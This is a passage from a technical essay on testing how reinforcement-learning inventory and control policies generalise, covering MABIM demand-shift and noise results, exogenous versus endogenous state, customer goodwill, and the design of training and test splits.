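Yang and colleagues report that, excluding the hindsight policy, IPPO earned the most at every level. But its lead over recalculated base-stock, a classical rule, shrank as the shift grew, from 56% with no shift to 12% at level 4 and 2% at level 6.

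The level numbers don't rank the tasks by difficulty. Every method earned less at level 1 than with no gap, but from there the hindsight profit rose at each level, to nearly two and a half times its original value. Higher levels probably have higher average demand, which lets every policy sell more. IPPO earned 64% more at level 6 than with no gap, but this doesn't show that it generalises best to the largest shift. The fall at level 1 is harder to explain. It also appears at level 1 of the noise experiment, so the tasks with gaps and noise may differ from the standard task in some other way.

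The losses of the fixed (s, S) rule are odd too. In the kiosk example, an outdated order earned more after demand rose, although less than it could have. Here the outdated levels turned a profit of 8.18k into a loss of 48.52k, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how. Order fees alone cannot account for the loss, because even a daily order throughout the 40 months of data would cost only about 12k per product. Missed sales are also an unlikely cause, since the backlog charge for each is only a tenth of its margin. To make up the other 36k, the missed sales would have to be worth over 360k in margin, while the hindsight policy earned 21.72k.

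Excess stock is the most likely cause of the loss. When demand is higher, more products reach their reorder level at once, and the deliveries may no longer fit in the warehouse. If so, the size of the loss depends as much on the charge for a full warehouse as on how outdated the reorder levels are. This is a guess, because fixed base-stock also uses levels from the training data, yet it earned 5.48k in the same conditions.

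### Why hindsight is not a ceiling

Yang and colleagues divide by the hindsight profit because, they write, a policy optimised on the test data performs best. But in their own results, both IPPO and QTRAN earned more than the hindsight policy with no gap, and QTRAN also did so with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 products.

An (s, S) rule has only two numbers per product, which stay the same throughout the test period, so the hindsight policy can make little use of its information about the future. A learned policy can order more when the purchase price is low, or less when the warehouse is nearly full.

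The search for the best (s, S) levels also seems to miss some good ones. In the three-warehouse task, fixed base-stock earned 8.45k and hindsight (s, S) only 8.27k. A base-stock rule is an (s, S) rule with s one unit below S, so if both rules count stock in the same way, a complete search over (s, S) levels on the test data would do at least as well as any fixed base-stock rule. One possible reason is that the search treats each product or warehouse separately, although they affect one another.

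A ratio of 1 therefore has no special meaning in these tables. IPPO's ratio of 0.74 at gap level 6 means it earned at least 26% less than the best policy could have.

### How scaled orders help with a shift

When average demand rises from 20 to 30, an agent that keeps choosing m = 3 will order 50% more within three weeks, even though its policy hasn't changed. After 7 days, the 21-day average is about 23 and the order is 70, rising to 80 after 14 days. The order formula therefore makes part of the adjustment that a generalisation test is supposed to measure.

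In the kiosk example, the best order for a mean demand of 100 was 117 copies, or 1.17 times the mean. If the agent learned this multiple instead of the number 117, it would order 164 copies when the mean rose to 140, close to the best order of 157.

| Test demand | Regret with a fixed order of 117 | Regret with a fixed multiple of 1.17 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean 140, standard deviation 20 | 142 | 3 |
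| Mean 60, standard deviation 20 | 58 | 3 |
| Mean 100, standard deviation 40 | 11 | 11 |

These figures apply only if the new average is known exactly. Estimating it from 21 days of sales adds another 1 or 2 a day to the regret in the first two rows. The regret is also higher during the first three weeks, while the estimate still includes old sales.

The multiple removes nearly all the regret from a shift in the mean, but it doesn't reduce the regret from added noise, which leaves the mean unchanged. It slightly increases that regret, because noise makes the 21-day average less steady and the order moves with it. At a standard deviation of 40, the order typically differs from 117 by about 10 copies, which costs roughly another 5 a day.

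MABIM is more complicated than the kiosk, since the right multiple also depends on stock, goods in transit and free space. Scaling the orders is not enough by itself, because a policy can still choose bad multiples when its observations differ from those in training. QTRAN uses the same scaled orders as IPPO, and its ratio fell to 0.45 at the largest gap.

Still, the methods that follow recent demand did much better under large gaps than those that don't. At level 6, IPPO and recalculated base-stock stayed above 0.7, while both fixed rules were at 0.25 or below. MABIM's generalisation test exposes rules that cannot adjust, but it gives much weaker evidence that IPPO learned something general about ordering.

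Yang and colleagues do not report two experiments that would help separate the effect of learning from that of scaling. One is to train IPPO to choose order quantities directly. The other is to set the levels of the (s, S) rule in days of recent demand, so that the rule adjusts in the same way as the agents.

Rescaling the observations may also help the agents adjust. During training, Yang and colleagues rescale observations and rewards using a rolling average and standard deviation. If these rolling figures keep updating during the test, they will gradually make the shifted demand look normal again, but if they are frozen after training, the agent will see values outside its usual range. The paper mentions the rolling figures only in connection with training.

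### Results with added noise

The next table has the same layout. Agents trained with noise here, and the fixed rules took their levels from noisy training data.

| Noise level | Fixed base-stock | Recalculated base-stock | Fixed (s, S) | IPPO | QTRAN | Hindsight (s, S) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.29 (0.71) | 6.32 (0.72) | 8.18 (0.93) | 9.83 (1.12) | 9.07 (1.03) | 8.81 |
| 1 | 4.22 (0.70) | 3.83 (0.64) | 5.11 (0.85) | 6.47 (1.08) | 5.96 (0.99) | 6.01 |
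| 2 | 4.48 (0.57) | 5.25 (0.67) | 6.64 (0.85) | 8.02 (1.02) | 6.51 (0.83) | 7.85 |
| 3 | 4.36 (0.44) | 6.62 (0.67) | 8.10 (0.82) | 9.81 (0.99) | 7.31 (0.74) | 9.89 |
| 4 | 4.92 (0.30) | 7.57 (0.46) | 8.30 (0.51) | 9.20 (0.56) | 8.10 (0.50) | 16.31 |
| 5 | 5.01 (0.27) | 9.31 (0.50) | 9.31 (0.50) | 10.01 (0.53) | 9.44 (0.50) | 18.74 |
| 6 | 7.26 (0.33) | 10.48 (0.48) | 10.14 (0.47) | 12.15 (0.56) | 9.84 (0.45) | 21.72 |

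IPPO again earned more than every policy except the hindsight policy at every level. The fixed (s, S) rule did far better than in the other experiment, staying profitable throughout and coming second to IPPO at levels 2 to 4. Its s and S values came from data with the same kind of noise, so they still suited the test. The two experiments therefore measure different things, as Yang and colleagues intended, since a fixed rule can cope with noise it has been tuned for and still fail badly when demand shifts.

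Every method earned more at noise level 6 than with no noise, whereas in the kiosk example adding noise lowered the profit of even the best order. The most likely explanation is that the noise also raised average demand, which happens if the simulator cuts off negative demand at zero. The experiment would then change average demand as well as noise, although agents would have trained on both.

### The repeated hindsight figures

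A more serious problem is that the hindsight column has the same values as in the gap table at levels 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 (6.01k, 9.89k, 16.31k, 18.74k and 21.72k). Only level 2 differs, with 9.74k in the gap table and 7.85k in the noise table. Two different sets of demand data are unlikely to produce five identical profits.

The repeats would make sense if both experiments used the same test data at those levels, because the hindsight policy depends only on the test data. But recalculated base-stock keeps updating from recent demand, so it would then have earned about the same in both experiments, and at level 4 it earned 11.28k with the gap and 7.57k with the noise.

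A copying error is more likely, at least at noise levels 4 to 6, where gap results may have ended up in the noise table. If training and test demand have the same noise, (s, S) levels tuned on the training data should do nearly as well as those tuned on the test data. Hindsight (s, S) earned about 20% more than fixed (s, S) at noise levels 1 to 3, but 97% more at level 4 and 114% more at level 6. The hindsight figures fit well with the rest of the gap table. Recalculated base-stock stays between 0.64 and 0.73 of hindsight at every gap level, but under noise it drops from 0.67 at level 3 to 0.46 at level 4.

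The drop in IPPO's ratio from 0.99 at level 3 to 0.56 at level 4 overstates its loss of robustness. Its profit fell only from 9.81k to 9.20k, and the rest of the drop comes from the change in the hindsight figure. If hindsight had kept its level 3 lead of 22% over fixed (s, S), it would have earned about 10.1k at level 4, and IPPO's ratio would be about 0.91.

Comparing IPPO with fixed (s, S) avoids the doubtful figures. IPPO earned 20% more with no noise, 21% more at noise level 3, 11% at level 4, 8% at level 5 and 20% at level 6. Its lead was smaller at levels 4 and 5, but there is no sign that heavy noise hurts IPPO more than it hurts a simple rule tuned on noisy data.

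Yang and colleagues describe the gap only as an offset and the noise only as random. In their account of the experiments, they don't give the size of any level or the distribution of the noise. They also don't say whether every product gets the same offset, or what happens to negative demand. Anyone with the twelve demand files could check the averages and rerun the hindsight search without training any agents. Liu and his co-authors left the generalisation and robustness tasks out of the experiments in their 2024 paper, so it doesn't provide these details either.

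### Whether the rankings hold up

The demand tests all use a setting in which IPPO does well. Yang and colleagues found that it did much worse in some of their other tasks, even though the training and test conditions were the same.

| Task | IPPO | QTRAN | Fixed (s, S) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard: 200 products, one warehouse | 9.83k | 9.07k | 8.18k |
| 2,000 products | 1.96k | 8.32k | 6.69k |
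| Three warehouses | 4.25k | 8.09k | 7.92k |
| A quarter of the standard capacity | −1.90k | 2.04k | 3.32k |

With three warehouses, IPPO met only a small part of demand. When IPPO controlled only the upstream warehouse and a base-stock rule controlled the others, profit rose from 4.25k to 10.14k. IPPO's first place in the demand tests is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle a shift in a larger or more crowded system.

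It is also unclear how much the results would vary between training runs, because the tables give one figure per method and task, with no interval and no count of runs. This matters most where the differences are small, as with IPPO's 2% lead at the largest gap. A learned policy can vary a lot between runs because training starts from random values and explores at random. Yang and colleagues describe QTRAN's training as substantially unstable.

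The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues offers a rough check. They used a language model, GPT-4, to write code that rules out implausible orders during training, and they ran ordinary IPPO for comparison. Their 500-product task has the same capacity per product as the 2023 version, and they trained IPPO for the same number of steps. They averaged three runs but do not report the spread for their MABIM results. Their profits appear to be totals over all products, so the table below divides them by 500.

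| Method, 500 products in one warehouse | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed base-stock | 6.93k | 7.64k |
| Recalculated base-stock | 7.71k | 8.03k |
| Fixed (s, S) | 9.09k | 8.88k |
| IPPO | 11.21k | 6.04k |

The classical rules' earnings differed by no more than about 10% between the two papers. IPPO earned 46% less in the 2024 paper than in the 2023 one and fell from first place to last. When capacity was lowest, however, IPPO improved relative to fixed (s, S). It lost money in the 2023 paper while fixed (s, S) made a profit, but it did better than fixed (s, S) in the 2024 paper. Those low-capacity tests used 200 products in the 2023 paper and 100 or 500 in the 2024 one.

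Some of the change may come from the training settings. The later IPPO could change its policy more in each update, and it collected four episodes before updating instead of one. The simulator may also have changed between the papers, though the steady results of the classical rules suggest any such change was small. Whatever the cause, IPPO's profit on nominally the same task nearly halved, so a lead of 2%, or even 20%, from a single set of results could easily disappear if someone retrained the agents.

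## External demand and internal state as separate sources of change

In MABIM's demand tests, the designers decide how demand changes, and the agents cannot affect it. Other changes depend on what an agent does. For example, a shop that keeps running out of water may lose customers, and its policy then faces lower demand than a policy that kept water in stock. When policies affect their own conditions in this way, a tester can no longer give them all the same test.

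### Influence and location

A variable is exogenous if the agent's actions cannot influence it, and endogenous if they can. This distinction is easy to confuse with MABIM's distinction between external context (demand) and internal context (product features), which is based on where a condition belongs. For example, a supplier's lead time is internal because it belongs to the product record, but it is exogenous for a small shop that cannot make its supplier deliver faster.

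| | Exogenous | Endogenous |
|---|---|---|
| External | Weather; demand from customers who don't react to empty shelves | Customers' goodwill towards the shop |
| Internal | A product's lead time and purchase cost | Stock on the shelf; a robot's battery charge |

Where a variable belongs in this table can depend on the business. A very large retailer might lengthen its own lead times by ordering more than its suppliers can quickly make. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, tested for such effects at Amazon. Their simulator treats demand, prices, purchase costs and lead times as exogenous. In a year-long randomised deployment covering about 20,000 products, they compared these variables between products managed by a new learned policy and products under the old policy. If the variables were exogenous, the groups should differ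 only by chance. The results for prices and costs were consistent with this, but demand and lead times showed small, statistically significant differences, so they were only approximately exogenous.

### Separating the part no policy can change

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition. They divide the state into an exogenous part x and an endogenous part e, and require the transition function to factor as

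$$P(e', x' \mid e, x, a) = P(x' \mid x)\; P(e' \mid x, e, a)$$

where a is the action and primes mark the next step. Neither the action nor e appears in the first factor. For the shop, x could be demand and e the stock. Demand affects tomorrow's stock, but neither stock nor orders affect tomorrow's demand.

Suppose the reward also splits into a sum, with one term that depends only on x and another that may depend on everything. The highest return that the agent can expect from any state then splits in the same way:

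$$V(e, x) = V_{\text{exo}}(x) + V_{\text{end}}(e, x)$$

No policy can change the exogenous term, so a policy that is optimal for the endogenous rewards alone is also optimal for the whole problem.

The newspaper kiosk's daily profit splits like this:

$$\underbrace{8D}_{\text{exogenous}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left[\,2\max(Q-D,\,0) + 8\max(D-Q,\,0)\,\right]}_{\text{cost of the mismatch}}$$

The exogenous term is what the kiosk would earn if its order always matched demand. The bracket is the cost of ordering too many copies or too few. When mean demand rose from 100 to 140, the old order's profit and regret both went up, because the exogenous term rose by 320 and the order's mismatch cost rose from 56 to 198.

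Dietterich and colleagues wanted the split mainly to speed up learning, since rewards that swing for outside reasons make it hard to tell which actions help. They prove that removing the exogenous reward lowers an upper bound on the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}[B_x] > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}[B_x, B_e]$$

where $B_x$ and $B_e$ are the exogenous and endogenous parts of the return. The kiosk meets this condition easily. At its best order the two parts are uncorrelated, and the standard deviation falls from 167 for daily profit to 46 for the mismatch cost. A tester could therefore measure the average mismatch cost as precisely as the average profit with about a thirteenth as many days.

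In a simulator built from five days of mobile-network data, agents trained on an estimated endogenous reward converged after 165 steps. By then, agents trained on the full reward had made only 73% of the same improvement, and they needed another 90 steps to make the rest. The condition can fail when the endogenous and exogenous parts of the reward tend to cancel each other out. In a test problem that Dietterich and colleagues designed to violate the condition, an agent with the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one with the full reward.

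### Replaying demand

External demand does not depend on the agent's actions, so any given sequence of demand is equally likely under every policy. A tester can therefore record one sequence and run each policy against it. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) notes that this makes historical data usable for evaluating any policy. The tester still has to simulate stock levels, because the recorded levels depend on what the policy in use at the time ordered.

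Replay makes comparisons much more precise. In the earlier comparison between orders of 117 and 134 copies, running each order on a separate set of 365 noisy days would raise the standard error from nearly 4 to about 23, twice the difference of 11 that the tester wants to measure.

Sales records are a poor substitute for demand records because they leave out unmet demand. Replaying them would hide the advantage of a policy that stocks more. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) therefore corrects historical data before using it as a simulator.

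The location of stock can also matter. In an example from *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025), a retailer keeps 10 units in New York and none in Los Angeles, so when a customer in Los Angeles orders 4 units, they have to ship from New York. If the retailer had put 5 units in each city, the same order would ship locally. Demand is unchanged, but the old records contain no local shipments to learn from. If faster delivery also attracted more customers, replaying the old demand would be wrong as well.

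The simulated internal state can be inaccurate even when the demand is correct. Wang and colleagues replayed the real exogenous data from two Amazon deployments and simulated the rest. Their simulated totals for arriving goods were off by about 13% in the first deployment and 12% in the second. In the first, simulated sales matched real sales almost exactly in scale, but real orders were about 70% as large as simulated ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that operational limits on orders, which the simulator leaves out, may explain the gap.

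### When stockouts drive customers away

The inventory benchmark gym-invmgmt has an option that makes replay of demand impossible. Barati and Hu give customers a goodwill level s, which multiplies mean demand. It changes after every period:

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \max(0.2,\; 0.90\,s_t) & \text{if any demand went unmet} \\ \min(2.0,\; 1.01\,s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Goodwill falls by 10% after a stockout and recovers by 1% after any period without one. Trends, seasons and shocks in demand still come from outside, but the policy's past stockouts also affect demand because goodwill scales it.

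A policy has to avoid stockouts in a large share of periods to keep its customers. Call that share ρ. Ignoring the floor and the cap, the logarithm of goodwill changes on average by

$$\rho \ln 1.01 + (1-\rho) \ln 0.90$$

per period. Setting this to zero and solving for ρ gives the threshold:

$$\rho_{\min} = \frac{\ln(1/0.90)}{\ln(1/0.90) + \ln 1.01} = \frac{0.1054}{0.1054 + 0.00995} \approx 0.914$$

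Goodwill drifts towards the floor if a policy avoids stockouts in fewer than 91.4% of periods, because recovering from each stockout takes more than ten periods without one. The formula treats ρ as constant, but ρ stays constant only if the policy keeps adjusting its stock to the changing demand.

The kiosk falls short of this threshold. With its best order, it runs out on one day in five. If its customers behaved as in gym-invmgmt and it recalculated the order daily for current demand, it would typically run out on 6 days out of 30 and stay in stock on the other 24. Goodwill would fall to 0.90⁶ × 1.01²⁴, or about 0.67, of its starting level, and the kiosk would lose about a third of its customers.

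A kiosk that kept ordering 117 copies would do better. It would run out less often as demand fell, and demand would stop falling at around 90 customers a day. The kiosk could also protect its goodwill from the start by ordering about 127 copies, which would reduce its immediate profit by only about 7 a day.

This reverses a result from MABIM, where methods that follow recent demand coped best with large shifts. Here, such methods order less after customers leave, so the stockouts continue. A policy that performs well with exogenous demand can therefore still drive customers away when its stockouts affect demand.

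The fill rate, the share of demand that a business meets, would be a poor warning sign of falling goodwill. The kiosk's order of 117 meets about 98% of demand, but missing one sale lowers goodwill as much as missing fifty.

Goodwill also weakens the clairvoyant reference. With exogenous demand, Barati and Hu give a planner the whole demand sequence and solve for the most profitable plan. With goodwill, demand depends on the plan, so they cannot give the planner a fixed sequence in advance. They search, from pessimistic and optimistic starting points, for a plan and a demand sequence that are consistent with each other. A consistent pair may not be the most profitable one, so Barati and Hu do not treat the result as a certified upper bound, and a policy's distance from it may understate the true regret.

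A tester can still replay the exogenous parts of demand, such as the seasonal pattern and each day's random numbers. Any remaining differences in demand would then come from the policies. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) formally models such problems by making the probability of the next context depend on the states, actions and contexts so far.

### Allogenic and autogenic context

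Biedenkapp proposes a similar division for contextual reinforcement learning in general. Allogenic context, such as gravity, the layout of a maze or the weight of a payload, comes from the environment and does not depend on the agent's actions. Autogenic context, such as battery charge, worn motors or a goal the agent sets for itself, arises from the agent's behaviour, internal state or learning.

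Biedenkapp also argues that allogenic and autogenic context change on different timescales. Allogenic context stays roughly constant for long stretches and occasionally changes abruptly, as when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass. Autogenic context changes more often and more smoothly, though still more slowly than the agent's observations. He concludes that agents may need separate learning mechanisms for the two.

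Biedenkapp's timescales fit robots better than shops, and his proposal includes no experiments. Daily demand is exogenous but changes every day, though one could reply that the context is the distribution of demand, which changes slowly, rather than each day's number of customers. Goodwill is harder to reconcile with the timescales, since it depends on the agent but drops by 10% at once. Some of Biedenkapp's own examples don't fit either. He lists limb failure as autogenic, although a limb can break suddenly, and the robot meets the grass because its own actions took it off the path. How fast a variable changes is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the agent can influence it.

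Biedenkapp acknowledges that the classification depends on the point of view. Other agents are allogenic context if they follow a fixed plan and autogenic if they react to the learner. Point of view also matters in MABIM's warehouse chain, where demand is exogenous for the warehouse that sells to customers but not for the one above it. If the upper warehouse delivers too little, the lower one may order more the next day, so the upper agent can influence its own demand.

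### Changing the context during training episodes

Most of the experiments so far keep the context fixed within each episode. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, varied it during training episodes to see whether this improved training. They tested agents only in fixed contexts, so their results do not show whether agents can cope with a context that changes during use. Their schedules included smooth waves, steady drifts, random walks and sudden jumps. None depended on the agent's actions, so every change was exogenous.

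The agents were trained with PPO on three simulated tasks. The context that varied was the length of the pole in CartPole and the position of a load in the other two tasks, a two-legged walker and a racing car. The test contexts lay inside, below and above the training range. Only some agents received the context as an input. The table gives the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores from repeated training runs.

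| Training | CartPole | Walker | Racing car |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed context, visible | 429.0 | 31.0 | −85.9 |
| Fixed context, hidden | 410.0 | 91.9 | 103.6 |
| Best schedule, visible | 468.2 | 151.4 | −35.2 |
| Best schedule, hidden | 462.9 | 131.1 | 592.3 |

The best schedule beat fixed-context training in every comparison. In CartPole, the difference was clearest with poles longer than any in training. Agents trained with fixed contexts often did well on these poles midway through training and then got worse, while many schedules limited this decline. Seeing the context helped agents on the simpler tasks when it varied, but on the racing task both kinds of agent that saw it ended with negative scores.

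These gains are probably somewhat overestimated. Mráz and Biedenkapp tried many schedules and picked the best by its score in the test contexts, which favours lucky schedules. The racing results also rest on only five training runs per condition, and the middle half of the scores for fixed, hidden contexts ranged from −59 to 379.

It is unclear why the schedules help. Mráz and Biedenkapp suspected that they lead agents into a wider range of situations, so they divided CartPole's four observed quantities into 20,736 cells and counted how many each agent visited. Agents visited between 6.5% and 6.9% of the cells under every training method, with no significant difference between methods. Mráz and Biedenkapp conclude that the benefit comes from the order in which agents experience states and contexts. But the cells do not record pole length. An agent trained on three fixed lengths and one trained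 on a smooth wave between them could visit the same cells, although the second would have experienced many more combinations of state and length. Part of the benefit may come from that variety.

### Walls, weather and hidden supply chains

*BEAVER* (Liu, Umenberger and Chen, 2025) tests heating and cooling controllers for buildings. It varies the walls' insulation, which is internal to the building, and the climate, which is external. The controller can influence neither, so both are exogenous. The endogenous variable is the room temperature. The agent does not receive the walls' properties or the climate type as a context input.

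The walls and the climate enter the simulation differently. Heat flows in through an outer wall at a rate of

$$\frac{T_{\text{outside}} - T_{\text{room}}}{R}$$

where R is the wall's thermal resistance. Changing the walls changes R, a parameter of the building's dynamics, while changing the climate changes the outside temperature and leaves the parameters alone.

Liu, Umenberger and Chen scored the controllers by expected utility, an average over different ways of weighing comfort against energy costs. Across five sets of walls, a controller trained in a single building scored between 9.14 and 9.47 thousand. Training on a mixture of walls made almost no difference, giving scores from 9.15 to 9.44 thousand. A controller trained in a warm marine climate scored 9.67 thousand there but between 8.71 and 9.58 thousand in five other climates. They conclude that this controller generalises poorly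 across climates.

That conclusion needs a further comparison. Keeping a building comfortable may cost more in a harsher climate even with the best possible controller, so some of the performance loss may be unavoidable. Training a separate controller for each climate would help to show how much was avoidable. The results also do not prove that climate matters more than wall insulation, because there is no natural way to match the size of a change in one to the size of a change in the other.

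The benchmark also never varies walls and climate in the same experiment, although the formula suggests that their effects combine. Suppose the room is at 20 °C, the air outside is at 10 °C and R is 2, so the room loses heat at a rate of 5. If the outside temperature falls to 0 °C, the rate rises to 10. Halving R has the same effect. Each change alone adds 5, but both together add 15, raising the rate to 20. Separate tests of poor insulation and cold weather could therefore fail to show how hard a poorly insulated building is to heat in winter.

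Batsis and Samothrakis (2024), in *Contextual reinforcement learning for supply chain management*, changed internal features and demand together. They generated supply chains at random, varying the number of levels, the lead times, costs, capacities and final price. They trained a PPO specialist for each chain, then trained one neural network to imitate the specialists using a description of the chain as an input.

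In new chains with the usual demand, the network did about as well as specialists trained on those chains, with a median score of 1.03 on a scale where the specialists' median was 1.00. The usual demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 99, with a mean of 54.5 and a standard deviation of 26. In a further set of chains, demand had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of about 8. The network's median fell to −1,309 on these chains, although it still received the correct description of each one. Demand had followed the same distribution in every training chain, so the network had no chance to learn how to respond to a different one.

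In another experiment, Batsis and Samothrakis hid the true description from the network. A search algorithm proposed descriptions, ran the network for one episode with each, and moved towards those that earned higher rewards. (Their formula for regret has the opposite sign, which looks like a slip, since the search raises rewards.) The network eventually outperformed both the specialists and its own results with the true description, even under the new demand. However, the specialists were not necessarily optimal, and the result was not zero-shot because the search needed many episodes in the test environment.

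The search succeeded without finding the true chain. With the usual demand, its descriptions stayed fairly close to the truth but did not converge on it, and with the new demand they moved far away. The search was using the description to adjust the network's behaviour, even when the description did not match the chain. An agent can therefore adapt well to a hidden context without identifying it.

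The tests omit one combination, familiar chains with new demand, so it is impossible to tell whether the new demand alone caused the collapse or whether unfamiliar chains made it worse.

### Crossing external and internal changes

A crossed design would fill that gap by testing the same trained policy in four conditions: the training context, new demand alone, new internal features alone, and both. For example, suppose the kiosk keeps ordering 117 copies when mean demand rises from 100 to 140, when the cost of a newspaper rises from 2 to 6, or when both rise. The cost is an internal feature of the product, though the kiosk cannot influence it.

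| Test context | Order of 117 earns | Best order | Best order earns | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training context | 744 | 117 | 744 | 0 |
| Higher demand | 922 | 157 | 1,064 | 142 |
| Higher cost | 277 | 95 | 323 | 46 |
| Both | 455 | 135 | 483 | 28 |

If the effects simply added up, the regret with both changes would be 142 + 46 = 188. The difference between the actual regret and this sum is the interaction:

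$$I = G_{\text{both}} - G_{\text{demand}} - G_{\text{internal}} + G_{\text{neither}} = 28 - 142 - 46 + 0 = -160$$

where G is the regret in each condition. The interaction is negative because higher demand calls for a larger order and a higher cost for a smaller one, so the changes largely cancel. A designer who tested only the combination would see a regret of 28 and might conclude that the policy adapts well, when it has not adapted at all.

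The sign of the interaction depends on the direction of the changes. If demand instead falls to 60 while the cost rises to 6, both changes reduce the best order size. The regret is then 264, compared with 58 for the lower demand and 46 for the higher cost when each is tested alone, so the interaction is +160. A positive interaction means that the combined regret exceeds the sum of the separate regrets. If the interaction is near zero, that sum predicts the combined regret well, at least for changes of that size.

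The higher cost lowers the fixed order's profit by 467 whether mean demand is 60, 100 or 140, because the kiosk pays 4 more for each of the same 117 copies. The interaction therefore appears only when that profit is compared with the profit from the best order for each context.

In their main benchmark, Barati and Hu run only 22 of their 32 combinations of network, demand, goodwill and treatment of unmet demand. They never combine goodwill with stationary demand, for example, so a designer cannot tell from their results whether goodwill does more damage when demand is also changing for external reasons.

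Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. If the four regrets have independent errors of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of each regret. Replaying the same random numbers in all four conditions can reduce this error. The designer can set only the starting value of an endogenous feature such as stock or goodwill, because the policy influences its later values.

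## Choosing training and test contexts for a generalisation test

The comparisons so far have taken the training and test contexts as given, but the designer of a test has to choose them. This choice is called the split, and the same policy can look reliable with one split and very poor with another.

### Building a split

Suppose the water shop's supplier now takes several days to deliver, and a designer wants to know whether a learned ordering policy copes with unfamiliar demand and unfamiliar delays. The work has six steps:

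1. Choose the features to vary. Here they are average daily demand and lead time, while prices and everything else stay fixed.
2. Set a training range for each feature, say 20 to 40 bottles a day and 2 to 6 days, and decide how far the test should go beyond it.
3. Sample the training contexts. An agent that trains on 10 pairs of demand and lead time has a harder task than one that trains on 1,000 pairs from the same ranges.
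4. Hold out the test contexts, and check that none of them is also a training context.
5. Freeze the policy, so that it learns nothing more.
6. Run it in each held-out context and record the return.

Kirk and colleagues let a frozen policy adapt using what it has observed earlier in the same episode, such as last week's sales, but it may not carry anything over to the next episode. They also treat the permitted amount of training as part of the test. Two papers that use the same simulator with different splits therefore report different tests, and Kirk and colleagues warn that such differences can favour one method over another.

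### Four kinds of test on one grid

The training contexts don't have to cover the whole range. For example, an agent might train on every demand level with a lead time of 2 days, and on every lead time with a demand of 20, but never on high demand and a long lead time together.

| Lead time | Demand 20 | Demand 30 | Demand 40 | Demand 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Training | Training | Training | Extrapolation |
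| 4 days | Training | New combination | New combination | Extrapolation |
| 6 days | Training | New combination | New combination | Extrapolation |
| 10 days | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation in both |

The designer can now run four kinds of test:

- A same-distribution test draws fresh contexts in the same way as the training contexts.
- An interpolation test uses values that lie between training values, such as a demand of 25 with a lead time of 2.
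- A new-combination test uses values that the agent has met separately but never together.
- An extrapolation test puts at least one feature outside its training range.

Same-distribution tests usually involve interpolation, but an interpolation test can also be out-of-distribution. For example, if an agent trains on demand from 20 to 25 and from 35 to 40, a test demand of 30 lies between training values but could never occur in training.

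Kirk and colleagues give two definitions of a new combination, which they call combinatorial interpolation. The first covers any context whose values have each appeared separately in training. The second requires the context to lie in the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains every training context. On the grid, the hull is a triangle with corners at (20, 2), (40, 2) and (20, 6). A demand of 30 with a lead time of 4 lies on its edge, but the other three new combinations fall outside.

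Their example has the same problem. Training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. They list (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) as new combinations, but both points are outside the convex hull of the training contexts. These combinations are new only in the sense that each value appeared separately in training.

None of these labels describes what the policy has to do. To avoid running out, the shop's stock on the shelf and on order must cover the lead time plus one more day, because tomorrow's order arrives a day after today's. Leaving aside any safety margin, the shop needs

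$$\text{stock level} = \text{daily demand} \times (\text{lead time} + 1)$$

The number of bottles required, which is demand multiplied by the lead time plus one, never exceeds 20 × 7 = 140 in the training contexts. A demand of 40 with a lead time of 6 is only a new combination of training values, but it requires 280 bottles. A demand of 60 with a lead time of 1 is extrapolation in both features, but it requires 120 bottles, which is within the training range.

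The difficulty also depends on how the agent represents its decision. Suppose an agent learned that raising demand from 20 to 40 adds 60 bottles to its original stock of 60, and that raising the lead time from 2 to 6 adds 80. For both changes together, it would stock 60 + 60 + 80 = 200 bottles instead of the 280 it needs. An agent that sets its stock level as a multiple of recent demand, much as MABIM's agents scale their orders, would stock the correct amount, because it learned in training that a lead time of 6 requires 7 days' worth of demand, and that multiple works for any demand.

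Kirk and colleagues roughly rank types of generalisation by difficulty. Interpolation along a feature with a natural order, such as demand, is likely to be easiest. New combinations involving an unordered feature, such as the choice of supplier, come next. Extrapolation along an ordered feature is harder, and an entirely new value of an unordered feature is hardest. They see no reason to expect agents trained with standard methods to act correctly at values entirely outside their training experience. To do so, the agents would need prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about how the environment varies, or a way to adapt during the episode.

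### Numbered levels and adjustable features

Many benchmarks don't let the designer build such a grid. Procgen, a set of video games from OpenAI, generates each level from a number called a seed. In the standard test, agents train for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and then play levels drawn from all the seeds.

Seeds make it easy to produce many different levels, but levels with nearby seed numbers are no more alike than levels with distant ones. If a generator produced shops from seeds, seed 17 might give a demand of 38 and a lead time of 6. The designer could not choose only long lead times, or be sure that a test combination was new, without checking what each seed had produced. Kirk and colleagues point out that, with seeds alone, the only meaningful choice is how many levels the agent trains on.

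Of the 55 environments they catalogued, 21 use seeds to set at least part of the context. They recommend combining seeds with direct control, so that a generator fills in details such as a maze's layout while the researcher sets the features under study. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) uses this kind of control to vary one visual factor at a time, so a drop in the score can be traced to that factor.

### The boxes of Packer and colleagues

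In an early systematic comparison, *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. The default version keeps every adjustable feature fixed. The random version draws each feature from a range around its default, and the extreme version draws from just outside that range. For a pendulum with a default length and mass of 1, the random version uses values from 0.75 to 1.25, and the extreme version uses 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5.

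The extreme version sets every feature to an extreme value at once. It never includes, for example, a pendulum with an extreme length and an ordinary mass, so it cannot show whether a policy fails because of one feature or the combination.

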